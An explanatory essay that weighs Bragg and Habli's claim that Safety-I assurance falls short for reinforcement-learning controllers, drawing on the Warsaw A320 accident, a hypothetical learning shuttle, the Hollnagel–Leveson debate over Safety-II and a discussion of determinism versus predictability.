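# Why Safety-I assurance falls short for adaptive systems that use reinforcement learning

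## How are safety-critical controllers approved, and what is reinforcement learning?

A safety-critical controller is a device or program that runs a physical process in which a mistake can injure or kill people. Examples include autopilots, anti-lock brakes, infusion pumps and the systems that shut down nuclear reactors. Before such a controller goes into use, an authority or an independent assessor normally has to accept evidence that it is acceptably safe. Engineers produce most of that evidence before the controller enters service, by predicting how it will behave, looking for ways that behaviour could cause harm, and testing the finished product against their predictions.

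Reinforcement learning produces a controller without engineers writing its rules by hand. A program tries actions, usually in a simulator, receives a numerical score for the results, and gradually learns behaviour that scores well. The engineers do not know in detail what behaviour it will learn. Some systems continue learning after they enter service, so their behaviour keeps changing.

In *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* (2018), John Bragg of the missile manufacturer MBDA and Ibrahim Habli of the University of York argued that the usual methods of assurance are of limited use for adaptive systems that use reinforcement learning. Assurance is justified confidence, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Bragg and Habli equated the usual methods with what the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel calls Safety-I, which defines safety as few things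 going wrong. They drew on his Safety-II, which defines safety as the ability to succeed under varying conditions. To judge their argument, one needs to know what the usual methods are.

### From a hazard to a certificate

A hazard is a potential source of harm. Bragg and Habli's example is a canister of gas at high pressure. The accident would be the canister bursting, and the risk depends on how likely that is and how much damage it would do. The manufacturer can lower the risk by using a stronger material and adding a valve that releases pressure before the walls give way. The hazard remains because the gas is still under pressure. A safety requirement specifies such a measure so that someone can build and check it, for instance by stating the pressure at which the valve must open.

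Engineers have systematic ways of finding what could go wrong. Fault tree analysis starts from one undesired event, such as the burst canister, and works backwards through the combinations of faults that could cause it. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), the tree contains only the faults the analyst considers realistic. Failure modes and effects analysis works forwards from a component. The analyst lists the ways the component can fail (a valve can stick open or stick shut) and traces what each failure would do to the system. Because this method considers failures one at a time, it can miss harm that occurs only when two happen together.

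Software can contribute to a hazard only through what it controls or monitors. *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, by Hawkins, Habli and Kelly, illustrates this with the braking logic of the Airbus A320-200, an example that lets readers trace a single requirement down through the levels of the design.

The aircraft slows down on the runway using wheel brakes, spoilers (panels that rise from the wings) and thrust reversers. The hazard is that deploying the spoilers or reversers in flight could be catastrophic, so the requirement is to deploy them only when the aircraft is on the ground. A computer can't detect this directly, so the designers had to define it using sensor readings. In simplified form, the software would raise the spoilers only if each of the two main landing gears carried more than 12 tons, or if the wheels were turning faster than 72 knots. For the reversers, only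 the weight condition counted. A programmer can write these rules in a few lines, and a tester can then enter weights and wheel speeds on either side of each threshold to check that the software responds correctly.

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain. The crew had banked the aircraft to the right for an expected crosswind but met a tailwind instead, so only one landing gear took weight. Its wheel skidded on a film of water and never reached 72 knots. Neither of the software's conditions for opening the spoilers and reversers was met, so they stayed shut, and the pilots could not override the software. The aircraft ran off the runway into an embankment, and two of the 70 people on board died.

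The software worked exactly as specified, and the high-level requirement was also valid, as Hawkins and colleagues explain. The mistake was in the step between them, which translated "on the ground" into 12 tons and 72 knots. This case is embarrassing for the traditional method, but it also shows one of its strengths. Each step from the hazard to the test left something that a person could read and dispute, so we can identify the step that was wrong.

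Engineers gather the analyses, requirements and test results into a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. The top claim rests on smaller claims, which rest on evidence such as a fault tree or a test record. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets a standard for acceptable safety in fully automated vehicles in the EU by defining the risk as unreasonable if it is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in a comparable service. The first global rules for driverless vehicles, which a UN forum adopted in June 2026, also require manufacturers to show that their system poses no unreasonable risk, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The draft of those rules called for a safety case made up of claims, arguments and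 supporting evidence, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*.

Certification is the formal acceptance of that evidence by an authority or independent assessor. A certified safety case still contains predictions about how the system will behave and what it will encounter. Bragg and Habli point out that when those predictions stop holding, confidence in the case falls and someone has to revisit it.

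The evidence required for a piece of software depends on its assurance level, a grade that reflects how much the software contributes to the risk of the whole system. Higher levels require more evidence, and the evidence must be more rigorous. Hawkins and colleagues give two examples. If the primary flight computer of the Boeing 777 failed, the crew could lose control of the aircraft, with no backup. It therefore needed the highest level of assurance, and its developers used triple redundancy and mathematical proofs. The reactor protection system at the British nuclear power station Sizewell B, taken as a whole, also needed the highest level. But the engineers could demand less of its software because a hard-wired system backs up the computerised one and fails in sufficiently different ways.

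Industries calculate the grade differently. *Software Safety Assurance and Standards* (2025), a blog post that restates part of the York paper, compares three standards. The aviation standard DO-178B bases the grade mainly on the severity of the outcome. IEC 61508, which applies across industries, bases it on how much the software has to reduce risk. The road vehicle standard ISO 26262 also includes controllability, which is roughly whether the people involved could still avert the harm. A driverless vehicle is likely to get little credit for controllability.

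### A shuttle that learns when to brake

A hypothetical driverless shuttle carries passengers along a fixed route between a railway station and a hospital. Vehicles of this type can be legally approved, since the European Commission's regulation covers fully automated vehicles on predefined routes. The shuttle's operational design domain, the stated conditions in which its makers intend it to work, is that route in daylight, without snow or ice, at no more than 6 metres per second (about 22 km/h). Conventional software steers the shuttle and detects objects. A learned controller only chooses the acceleration, ten times a second, with positive values to speed up and negative values to brake.

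Engineers have already put controllers much like this one on public roads. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lee, Bayen and colleagues, 2024) describes the algorithms behind what was, as of 2023, the largest field test of automated vehicles meant to smooth traffic. The test used 100 vehicles on the I-24 motorway in Nashville in November 2022, according to *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024). The car-following controller in *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) outputs a value from −1 (full braking) to 1 (full throttle), and its reward favours smooth and stable driving.

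The shuttle's task can be described directly in the terms of reinforcement learning, for which the standard reference is *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018). The state $s_t$ is the situation at time step $t$: the shuttle's speed, the distance to whatever is ahead, how fast that object is moving, and whether the road is wet. The action $a_t$ is the acceleration that the controller picks. The next state $s_{t+1}$ depends partly on chance, because a pedestrian at the kerb may or may not step out. The controller then receives a reward $r_{t+1}$, which is a single number. The engineers might give a small positive reward for progress, deduct a little for jerky driving and deduct 1,000 for a collision. They choose these numbers, which are the only specification of the shuttle's purpose used in learning.

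Real controllers rarely have access to the full state. For example, a child behind a parked van is part of the state but doesn't appear in any sensor reading. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls such problems partially observable.

The policy, written $\pi$, is the rule that turns what the controller observes into an action. It is often a neural network, a long formula with many numerical weights that are adjusted during training. A policy can be deterministic, with one fixed action for each state, or stochastic, with a probability for each possible action (*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, 2025).

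What should the policy aim for? The next reward alone would be a poor target, since accelerating towards a pedestrian earns a little progress right up to the moment of impact. Reinforcement learning therefore uses the return, the sum of all later rewards, with distant ones counting for less. The textbook chapter *Reinforcement learning* writes it as

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \, r_{t+k+1} = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

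where $\gamma$, the discount factor, is greater than 0 and at most 1. It looks like a technicality, but for the shuttle it matters a good deal. Take a collision about three seconds away, which at ten decisions a second means $k = 30$. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, the penalty of 1,000 enters today's sum as about 740. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, it enters as about 42, and a policy trained that way has much less reason to brake early.

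Because outcomes depend partly on chance, no policy can guarantee a particular return, so training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, the average over everything that might happen. A policy can have a high average even if it occasionally causes a disaster. Suppose that one policy never collides, while a faster one collides once in 100,000 trips but earns 0.02 more per trip through faster progress. Leaving discounting aside, a penalty of 1,000 per collision reduces the faster policy's average return by only 0.01 per trip. Its expected return is still 0.01 higher, so it is the better policy by the measure used in training.

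Engineers can address this by raising the penalty or by training the policy under a separate limit on expected harm, which is one of the methods called safe reinforcement learning. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, describe several of these methods but find that they do not provide systematic assurance across the controller's whole development. A well-chosen reward makes safe behaviour more likely, but an assessor still needs evidence that training produced that behaviour.

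For a shuttle with hand-written braking, by contrast, the assessor would get a rule, such as braking whenever the gap ahead is shorter than the distance needed to stop. At its full speed of 6 metres per second, with half a second's delay, the shuttle covers 3 metres before the brakes act. Braking at 3 metres per second squared takes another 6 metres, and a margin of 2 metres brings the threshold to 11 metres. A reviewer can redo that arithmetic, and a tester can put a dummy 12 metres ahead of the shuttle, then 10, to test the threshold.

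The learned controller has no such line to review, because whatever the shuttle does at 11 metres results from all the weights together. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) describes a change from rules that people write to rules that a program infers from data, so that a specification now has to cover the data and the learning process as well as the code.

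The early part of the chain from hazard to test still works when a controller learns. Imrie and colleagues studied a simulated delivery vehicle whose controller learns to reach a goal. A hazard and operability study, which is a structured review of how a system might deviate from its intended behaviour, showed that about 20 time steps inside certain zones would put the cargo at substantial risk. They derived a requirement from this in the usual way, limiting the vehicle to 20 time steps in an unsafe zone. The difficulty came afterwards because, they argue, it is hard to say whether a single action in a single state is safe, so one has to judge whole sequences of behaviour. The hazard, requirement and test remain, but there is no longer a readable step between the requirement and the test, where investigators of the Warsaw accident could find the mistake.

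### Frozen, reissued or still learning

Once the shuttle's policy exists, its operator can do three different things with it.

The operator can freeze the policy once engineers have trained it, so its weights do not change while the shuttle is in service. A frozen policy still responds to circumstances. If the training included wet roads, the shuttle may well brake earlier in the rain, but the rule that links rain to earlier braking stays the same.

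Alternatively, the operator can have the policy retrained offline and reissued. The shuttles record a winter of driving, engineers train a new policy on the recordings, and after testing they release it as version 2. Each version is frozen while the shuttles carry passengers. Numbered versions fit the European regulation, which provides for an identification number for the software relevant to an approval. The assessor has to decide how much of the evidence for version 1 still counts, because retraining to improve braking on wet leaves may also have changed braking on dry asphalt.

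Alternatively, the shuttle can keep learning in service. This is called runtime learning or online learning, and it means the policy changes in response to new experience, perhaps after every trip. By evening the weights differ from those an assessor examined that morning, and two shuttles that were identical when they left the factory will diverge as they meet different traffic. Bragg and Habli appear to have this case in mind when they write that tomorrow's program may make different decisions from today's because it has learned from experience. A frozen policy does not change in this way, so an argument that depends on such change does not automatically apply to it.

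Approval depends on evidence gathered before use. How well does that evidence support approval when a controller has learned its behaviour from rewards, and how much of it still applies if the controller keeps learning with passengers on board?

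## What do Safety-I and Safety-II mean?

Hollnagel, of the University of Southern Denmark, set out the distinction with Jörg Leonhardt, Tony Licu and Steven Shorrock in *From Safety-I to Safety-II* (2013). They wrote this white paper for EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic across Europe. Hollnagel's book *Safety-I and Safety-II* followed in 2014, and Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite (2015) adapted the white paper for healthcare under the same title.

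The distinction grew out of resilience engineering, which studies how complex systems, and especially the people working in them, cope with unplanned events. Fourteen researchers held the field's first symposium in Söderköping, Sweden, in 2004. In the *Prologue* to a book that followed in 2006, Woods and Hollnagel complained that hindsight has often dominated efforts to improve safety. After something bad happens, the company or the regulator tries to prevent that same thing from happening again. The book's third editor was Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who later wrote a book-length attack on Hollnagel's distinction.

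### What each view counts

In outline, Hollnagel contrasts the two views like this:

| | Safety-I | Safety-II |
|---|---|---|
| Safety means that | as few things as possible go wrong | as many things as possible go right |
| Accidents come from | failures and malfunctions | the same everyday adjustments that usually succeed |
| People are mainly | a liability or a hazard | a source of flexibility |
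| Variation in their work is | harmful, so managers should prevent it | inevitable and often useful, so managers should monitor and steer it |
| Managers study and count | accidents, incidents and unacceptable risks | ordinary work, especially events that happen often |

Safety-I uses a "find and fix" approach. Managers look for a failure, trace its cause, and then remove the cause or put a barrier in its way. This makes sense if analysts can understand a system by taking it apart, and if each part either works or has failed, an assumption Hollnagel calls bimodality. The assumption fits a light bulb, which shines until it burns out, but not an air traffic controller, because people work somewhat better on some days than on others and hardly ever stop functioning altogether.

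Hollnagel also thinks that Safety-I is wrong to focus on rare failures rather than the far more common successes. In 2012 the world's airlines flew about 37.5 million flights and had 75 accidents, or one for every 500,000 flights. Investigators study the accidents in detail, but hardly anyone asks why the other flights arrived safely. In *What is the full story about Safety-I and Safety-II?*, a podcast episode about the 2014 book, Provan and Rae point out that accidents are so isolated and extraordinary that each one is a very uncertain piece of data.

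Defining safety as having few accidents also means that a perfectly safe year leaves nothing to measure, so a manager can't show that the safety budget achieved anything. According to the EUROCONTROL paper, Safety-II avoids this problem because a safer organisation has more successes to count.

### A late delivery on a hospital ward

A hypothetical hospital ward can illustrate why success and failure would have the same source. The pharmacy delivers a drug in vials of 5 milligrams per millilitre. A nurse draws up 2 millilitres for a 10-milligram dose, and a colleague checks it against the prescription.

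When the delivery is late, as it often is, the nurse borrows a vial from the ward next door and the patient gets the dose on time. Nobody records this, because nothing has gone wrong. On busy evenings the colleague checks the drug's name and the volume but not the strength, which has always been the same. Then the ward next door switches to vials of 10 milligrams per millilitre. The nurse borrows one and draws up the usual 2 millilitres, the colleague makes the usual quick check, and the patient receives 20 milligrams.

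A Safety-I investigation would probably identify the incomplete check as the error, and the hospital would issue a reminder or a stricter rule. Hollnagel would start by asking how the drug round normally succeeds. Staff rarely have quite enough time, information or supplies to work exactly as the procedure describes, so they adjust, and the same shortages make their adjustments approximate. These adjustments are nearly always good enough, but now and then several combine in a way nobody expected. A ban on borrowing would have prevented this overdose but would also have left patients waiting for their medicine on all the other evenings.

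Hollnagel calls the written procedure work-as-imagined and what the nurses do work-as-done. Air traffic control has the same gap between the two. In EUROCONTROL's later white paper *Systems Thinking for Safety*, Jean-Marc Flon, an operations manager at Paris Charles de Gaulle, writes that staff with conflicting goals have to make trade-offs, and that rigid regulation destroys their capacity to adapt. He adds that managers still need to draw clear lines between acceptable and unacceptable performance.

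Hollnagel defines resilience as the ability to keep operating by adjusting before, during or after a disturbance, which involves more than improvising well. He divides it into the abilities to respond, monitor, learn and anticipate. The nurses on the ward can respond because they know where to find a vial. Monitoring would require someone to notice that late deliveries are becoming more common. The staff could learn both from the overdose and from the evenings when borrowing worked. If the staff on the ward next door had anticipated trouble, they would have asked who borrows their vials before changing the strength.

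David Woods, who edited the 2006 book with Hollnagel and Leveson, uses "resilience" more narrowly, to mean coping with surprises. He calls coping with foreseen challenges "robustness".

Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) is a tool for studying ordinary work. Dominic Cooper's critique of Safety-II, *The Emperor has no clothes* (2020), describes its steps. The analyst first lists the functions the work depends on, such as delivering, preparing and checking a drug, and then describes how the result of each can vary. For example, a delivery may be late or a check may be hurried. Next, the analyst works out which functions depend on which, and where ordinary variations could reinforce each other. This reinforcement is the "resonance" in the name. Finally, the analyst finds ways to monitor these combinations, so that staff can dampen the harmful ones and strengthen the useful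 ones.

An analyst using a fault tree could also identify how the overdose could happen. But borrowing a vial is not a fault on the evenings when it helps, so the tree would leave those evenings out. A FRAM analyst would ask about the borrowing anyway, because it's part of how the drug round gets done.

### Does anyone practise Safety-I?

Leveson (2020) writes in *Safety III* that in 40 years of safety engineering she has not come across an industry that approaches safety in the way Hollnagel describes. Investigating accidents is a small part of engineers' work. Mostly they try to identify hazards while they are still designing a system, and then eliminate or control them. American defence projects have done this since the 1950s under the name System Safety.

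One of her cases is the US Navy, which used to lose a submarine in peacetime every two or three years. After losing the USS *Thresher* in 1963, the Navy set up SUBSAFE, a programme that deals with a single hazard, the inability to control flooding and recover from it. By 2020 it had not lost a submarine in the programme. This comparison can't separate the effect of SUBSAFE from everything else that changed in those decades. But it does count against the charge that safety engineers only react, because the Navy kept SUBSAFE going for 57 years without losing a submarine in the programme.

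Leveson thinks Hollnagel confused two fields. Much of the effort in workplace safety has gone into procedures and workers' behaviour. The safety of engineered products such as aircraft and reactors has a different history, and its engineers expect human operators to be flexible when something unexpected happens.

Engineers also don't have to blame every accident on a broken part. In the Warsaw landing, which Leveson uses as an example too, the components met their specifications, and the accident came from how they interacted. Hollnagel calls such outcomes emergent and says that nobody can explain them by tracing a linear chain of causes. Leveson agrees that a linear chain can't explain the accident, but considers it easy to explain by looking at the interactions. In her approach, which she calls Safety-III, an accident results from inadequate control over a hazard, whether or not anything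 failed.

Leveson partly agrees with Hollnagel. She reprints his comparison of Safety-I and Safety-II and adds a column for safety engineering as practised today, in which accidents still come from "linear chains of failure events". So Hollnagel seems to be wrong about how reactive engineers are, but roughly right about how many of them explain accidents. In *Safety-III*, an update with more examples from hospitals, Leveson (2026) also criticises such older methods. She writes that hospitals are introducing failure modes and effects analysis while other industries are phasing it out because it can't handle complex systems.

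### What does it mean for things to go right?

Leveson's objection to the definition of Safety-II is harder to answer. Many things can go right without making anyone safer. A chemical plant can meet its daily quota and release toxic chemicals on the same day. A hospital can raise its profits by employing fewer people, which probably makes the patients less safe. To count only the successes that matter for safety, one first has to identify the harms they avoided, which means considering hazards again.

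Hollnagel's fuller definition refers to "intended and acceptable outcomes". This wording somewhat narrows what counts as a success, but it doesn't specify who decides what is acceptable. It also weakens the claim that Safety-II makes improvement easier to measure, since the number of successes can rise while the risk stays the same or grows.

Learning from success has a related weakness. As Leveson points out, an operator can repeat an action many times without an accident simply because the other conditions for one have not yet occurred together. The nurses in the example had plenty of successful evenings to learn from, all of which made borrowing look safe. A Safety-II analyst could fairly reply that the point of studying those evenings is to discover what their success depended on. But the analyst would then have to ask what could happen if the strength of the vials changed, which is a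 question about a hazard and doesn't follow from a list of successes.

Leveson would rather change the design. Her example is the tubes that carry oxygen, food and medication to a patient. If their connectors don't fit each other, nobody can attach a tube to the wrong line. The ward's equivalent would be for the whole hospital to stock a single strength of the drug, so that nurses could keep borrowing it without causing this particular overdose.

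She argues more generally that people can only be as resilient as the design allows. They need to be able to see that something dangerous is happening, get accurate information about it, and take some action that will help. At the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, the tsunami flooded vital electrical equipment in the basement, and resourceful operators could not make up for the missing power. The pilots at Warsaw were similarly constrained because the software would not let them override it.

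### The evidence for Safety-II

Cooper finds no peer-reviewed evidence that Safety-II or two related movements, Safety Differently and Human and Organizational Performance, improve safety or reduce injuries. Apart from FRAM, he writes, they have no practical methods of their own and borrow those of Safety-I. If injuries fell at a company that adopted Safety-II, it would therefore be hard to tell which set of ideas caused the drop. Cooper also disputes that the three movements' ideas are new, because analysts have compared planned work with actual work since the 1960s.

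Some of Cooper's supporting arguments are weaker than his main one. He notes that if 99.9% of 125 million American workers stayed unharmed, as many as 125,000 could die in a year, whereas 5,333 died of injuries at work in 2019. The arithmetic is correct, but Hollnagel is arguing about which events to study, not proposing 99.9% as an acceptable rate. Cooper also cites deep-sea fishing, where skippers who decide alone keep fishing in worse and worse conditions, and where formal safety structures halve the rate of fatal incidents. This is good evidence for formal safety structures but weaker evidence against Safety-II, because a skipper working alone under commercial pressure need not be doing any of the monitoring or learning that Hollnagel recommends.

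The Australian construction industry comes closer to a test. Since 1994 it has used "positive performance indicators", which measure what companies do to manage safety instead of how many people get hurt. According to Cooper, researchers have rarely found reliable links between these indicators and safety outcomes. This doesn't refute Hollnagel, because the indicators are older than Safety-II and measure management activity more than everyday adjustment, but it does show that a positive measure should be checked against harm before anyone relies on it.

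Both sides can find support in FRAM results. Cooper cites a 2018 healthcare study by Raben and colleagues, in which a FRAM analysis identified 40 sources of variation, 39 of them related to staff behaviour. A supporter of Safety-II would take this as confirmation that people's adjustments keep the work going. Leveson, however, complains that Safety-II concentrates on operators and neglects the design of the system around them, and this finding is unlikely to change her mind.

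### Rivals or complements?

In the EUROCONTROL paper, published years before either critique, Hollnagel and his co-authors call the two views complementary and do not propose abolishing Safety-I. They argue that most adverse events are simple, or simple enough for familiar methods, so organisations can keep many of their existing practices. Safety-II is for the growing number of cases where those methods don't work. This partly answers Leveson's fear that Safety-II will take resources away from preventing hazards.

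But Hollnagel has not always been so conciliatory. The same white paper says that organisations cannot manage safety by constraining normal work. Leveson quotes a stronger statement from his 2018 book, *Safety-II in Practice*, that efforts to make everything go well should replace efforts to stop things going wrong. Yet some safety measures do constrain normal work, such as a rule that two people must check a dose or a device that stops a machine from starting while its guard is open. Even if the two views are described as complementary, an organisation that wants to combine them still has to decide which constraints to keep.

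Part of the disagreement may come from comparing the ideal of one approach with the everyday practice of another. Lawton (2018) argues in *It Ain't What You Do (But the Way That You Do It)*, a commentary on patient safety, that Safety-I shouldn't be dismissed just because strategies adopted in its name often fall short of its original systems thinking. Hollnagel's description of Safety-I may well fit a hospital that responds to each incident by adding another rule. Leveson's best examples come from submarines and aviation, where organisations have spent decades and a lot of money on prevention.

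Leveson and resilience engineers still disagree about how far to rely on people. According to the Surfing Complexity blog post *safe by design* (2020), Leveson regards dependence on human adaptation as dangerous because it means the designers have not controlled the hazards. Resilience engineers regard it as unavoidable because every design is incomplete. Both views have merit on the ward. Stocking a single strength of a drug permanently removes one hazard, but staff will eventually face a shortage that nobody designed for. *A risk science perspective* (Aven, 2022) observes that the literature on these approaches has paid only limited attention to risk, and argues that the concepts of risk analysis would help in deciding which approach suits a given case.

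### A theory about people

Hollnagel developed the distinction for organisations and the people in them, not as a test for approving software. The EUROCONTROL paper accepts that technical components either work or fail (bimodality). It says that engineers design technology to vary as little as possible, and that people handle the variation the technology cannot. Its argument for welcoming variation is based on the record of pilots, controllers and engineers, whose adjustments help about 100,000 flights a day arrive safely.

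Bragg and Habli applied the distinction to reinforcement learning by comparing a system that adapts to feedback with a person who makes everyday adjustments and trade-offs. The comparison is a reasonable starting point, but people's good record of adjusting is not evidence that a learned policy will adjust equally well.

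## Is non-determinism really the obstacle?

The comparison with human adjustment is only half of Bragg and Habli's case. They also argue that Safety-I cannot do the job for learning systems, which would matter even to an assessor with no interest in Safety-II. The argument has four steps:

1. A Safety-I safety case rests on predictions, made at design time, of how the system will behave and interact with its environment.
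2. Nobody can predict the future state of a system that uses machine learning, and engineers can hardly foresee all the ways it might fail.
3. Constraints fixed at design therefore cannot assure its safety throughout its life.
4. Its safety must instead come from an ability to adapt to situations that nobody predicted, which is the Safety-II approach.

### Deterministic or predictable?

In their introduction, Bragg and Habli write that the traditional techniques depend on the "deterministic" nature of software. They later define a deterministic system as one that produces the same output from the same inputs, starting conditions or initial state, adding in brackets that it is "perhaps more accurately a 'predictable system'". Both times they cite José Faria's *Non-determinism and failure modes in machine learning* (2017). The four steps above require only that the system's behaviour can be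 predicted. In his later survey, *Machine Learning Safety* (2018), Faria similarly writes that features of machine learning make predicting and assessing its behaviour very different from predicting and assessing that of explicitly programmed software.

Later reviewers were less careful with the qualification. Tambon and colleagues describe the traditional approach as assuming a "deterministic (predictable)" system. They keep "predictable" but drop "more accurately", so the two terms look like synonyms. Imrie and colleagues leave out the qualification entirely and write of "traditional assurance methods based on deterministic behaviour (Safety-I)". Someone who knew the argument only from that sentence might conclude that randomness is the problem and that a deterministic controller would be fine.

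### Four properties, five controllers

This question involves at least four properties. A controller is deterministic if the same input and internal state always produce the same output. It is predictable if analysts can foresee its behaviour well enough to argue about its safety in advance. It is fixed if the rule linking its observations to its actions does not change in service. It is specified in advance if engineers wrote down the required behaviour, in enough detail to check, before they built it.

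The shuttle's hand-written 11-metre braking rule has all four. That may be why people confuse them. Other controllers have some of the properties without the rest:

| Controller | Deterministic | Predictable | Fixed | Specified in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written braking rule | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Frozen neural network | yes | partly | yes | its goal, but not its decisions |
| Frozen policy that samples its actions | no | partly, as frequencies | yes | its goal, but not its decisions |
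| Runtime learner with a fixed random seed | yes | only if its experience is known | no | its goal and learning method |
| Ordinary multithreaded software | often not | yes, where it matters | yes | yes |

A network frozen after training is a fixed calculation, so the same sensor readings always produce the same acceleration. In the trade-press article *AI certification*, Flaherty therefore calls the finished model deterministic and reports that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) classes it as "machine-learned", not "machine learning".

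Even when a policy is deterministic, analysts can't foresee the pattern of its outputs. The simulated delivery vehicle of Imrie and colleagues takes in 48 sensor readings. Even if each reading could have only ten values, there would be $10^{48}$ possible inputs, far too many to test them all. The developers trained the network with deep deterministic policy gradient, which learns a single action for each input. Over 500 trials from random positions, the vehicle spent an average of 15.51 time steps in unsafe zones, against a limit of 20. When the verification team started it 20 to 30 centimetres from an obstacle, the average rose to 23.48. Although the policy was deterministic and fixed, it took a targeted test to reveal that the average could exceed the limit.

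Even a one-line deterministic rule can be hard to predict from outside. Neidhoefer, Gibson and colleagues (2007), in *Determinism and Autonomy in the National Airspace System (NAS)*, imagine a drone that turns right if an obstacle is at zero degrees or more and left otherwise. It meets one obstacle at +0.01 degrees and the next at −0.01. An observer who can judge angles only to the nearest degree sees the same situation twice, but sees the drone turn in opposite directions. They call such a drone "ideally" deterministic but not "functionally" deterministic, because its behaviour is not repeatable within the limits of what the observer can measure.

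They also simulated five vehicles converging on one point. With a popular collision-avoidance method, tiny differences in the starting positions led to drastically different paths in four runs. With another guidance method, the paths stayed nearly the same even though the starting positions varied significantly. This difference would matter a great deal to a pilot in one of the vehicles, but a test that checked only whether each algorithm was deterministic could miss it.

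So predictability depends on who is predicting and what they know. Anyone who has read the drone's rule can say what it will do at −0.01 degrees, but an engineer who has every weight of a frozen network may still need to run the calculation to find out what the network will do.

### Chance and the order of execution

A policy that samples its actions is random by design. In some situation it might brake hard 98% of the time and gently 2% of the time. Nobody can say which it will do next, but engineers can put a bound on how often it causes harm. If the probability of a collision on each trip is $p$, and trips are independent, the probability of $n$ trips without one is

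$$(1-p)^n.$$

For $p = 0.001$ and $n = 3{,}000$ this is about 0.05. If the shuttle completes 3,000 test trips without a collision, its developers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below one in 1,000 trips. That limit is far too weak for a passenger service, but the same calculation works for stricter limits and more trips. The calculation assumes that the test trips resemble the trips in service and that the policy stays the same. A method that handles randomness well can therefore fail when the controller changes.

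Imrie and colleagues' requirements for their vehicle included reaching its goal at least 60% of the time and hitting the obstacle no more than 10% of the time. In 500 random trials, it collided in 5.4%, with a margin of error of about 2 percentage points, which is good evidence that it meets the collision requirement. It reached the goal in 60.8%, with a margin of about 4 points, which is too close to 60% to be good evidence either way. More trials could show whether it meets that requirement. A deterministic policy needs this kind of evidence too, because chance also enters through where obstacles are placed and, on a real road, how other people behave.

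*Non-Determinism and the Lawlessness of Machine Learning Code* (Cooper, Frankle and De Sa, 2022) distinguishes stochasticity from non-determinism, though both come from machine learning's reliance on randomness. The distinction is useful because software can be unrepeatable even if nobody designed a random choice into it. A multithreaded program runs several sequences of instructions at once, and the order in which they reach shared memory can vary from run to run, so the same input can lead to different internal states and sometimes to different outputs.

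*Testing in a Non-Deterministic World* (Firesmith and Binder, 2016) includes process control, power generation and vehicle control among its examples of non-deterministic systems, and assessors have long approved software in these fields. It recommends that testers judge a result against a set of acceptable outcomes instead of one expected output, and use statistics where the desired behaviour is itself random. It also acknowledges that bugs in such systems tend to be rare and intermittent, and that failures are hard to diagnose when testers can't reproduce them.

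Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues (2016) reach a similar view of multithreaded programs in *Verification of Adaptive Systems*, a study by NASA and Honeywell for the FAA. The exact moment when a processor performs one operation may vary dramatically, but this probably doesn't matter as long as the whole computation finishes before its deadline. They found the terms "deterministic" and "nondeterministic" so complicated that they stopped using them for the rest of the report.

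### A learner with no randomness

A program that keeps learning at runtime with a fixed seed is the hardest case to explain if non-determinism is the obstacle. Learning programs usually get their random numbers from a generator that starts from a number called the seed. If engineers fix the seed and repeat the same experience in the same order, and the hardware adds no variation, the program makes the same updates and ends with the same weights.

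Such a learner meets Bragg and Habli's definition of a deterministic system, since its current weights are part of its state. The program may well decide differently tomorrow, but it will start from a different state. Repeatability would help after an accident, because investigators with a complete log could reconstruct the policy that was in control at impact. It does little for an assessor who has to decide beforehand, without knowing what the shuttle will experience. As Wilkinson and colleagues point out, predicting how an adaptive system will perform requires knowing its learning history.

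Older work on aircraft shows the same confusion. In *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, a set of slides from the research institute SRI International, Rushby objects that adaptive control is "not a deterministic implementation of a fixed algorithm". Yet one of the designs he discusses adjusts its parameters by recursive least squares, a standard estimation method that uses no random numbers. That design departs from the guidelines because it is not "fixed".

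### Which steps hold for which controllers?

The claim that Safety-I relies on prediction holds for both frozen policies and those that keep learning at runtime. Wilkinson and colleagues independently describe safety assurance as based on the idea that engineers can specify, predict and verify correct behaviour before operation.

Specification is a problem in both cases. According to Google Research's *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (2021), a model's behaviour in deployment can vary even between training runs. Underspecification means, roughly, that the training data and tests leave open which of many possible models will result. Two training runs for the shuttle might produce policies that do equally well in every test but brake differently in an unusual kind of glare. An assessor can at least examine the policy if the operator freezes it, but if the shuttle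 learns in service, each update could leave it with a different one.

The claim that nobody can predict the system's future state applies differently to the two cases. For a frozen policy it is false as stated, because the rule does not change. Engineers may not know how the policy will respond to an input they haven't tried, but they can try more inputs, and the results will still apply to the same policy. Bragg and Habli nevertheless make the claim about machine learning in general. Their remark that wrong decisions are most likely "during the early operation of the system" makes sense for a learner that improves with experience, but doesn't obviously apply to a frozen policy.

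The claim is much stronger for runtime learning. The adjustable values are real numbers, so even a narrow permitted range contains infinitely many combinations, and Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that no amount of review or testing can show that all the requirements hold for all of them. They add that a tester may not know what output to expect, because the state has evolved through learning and cannot be observed. Without an expected output, the tester can't decide in the usual way whether the system passed.

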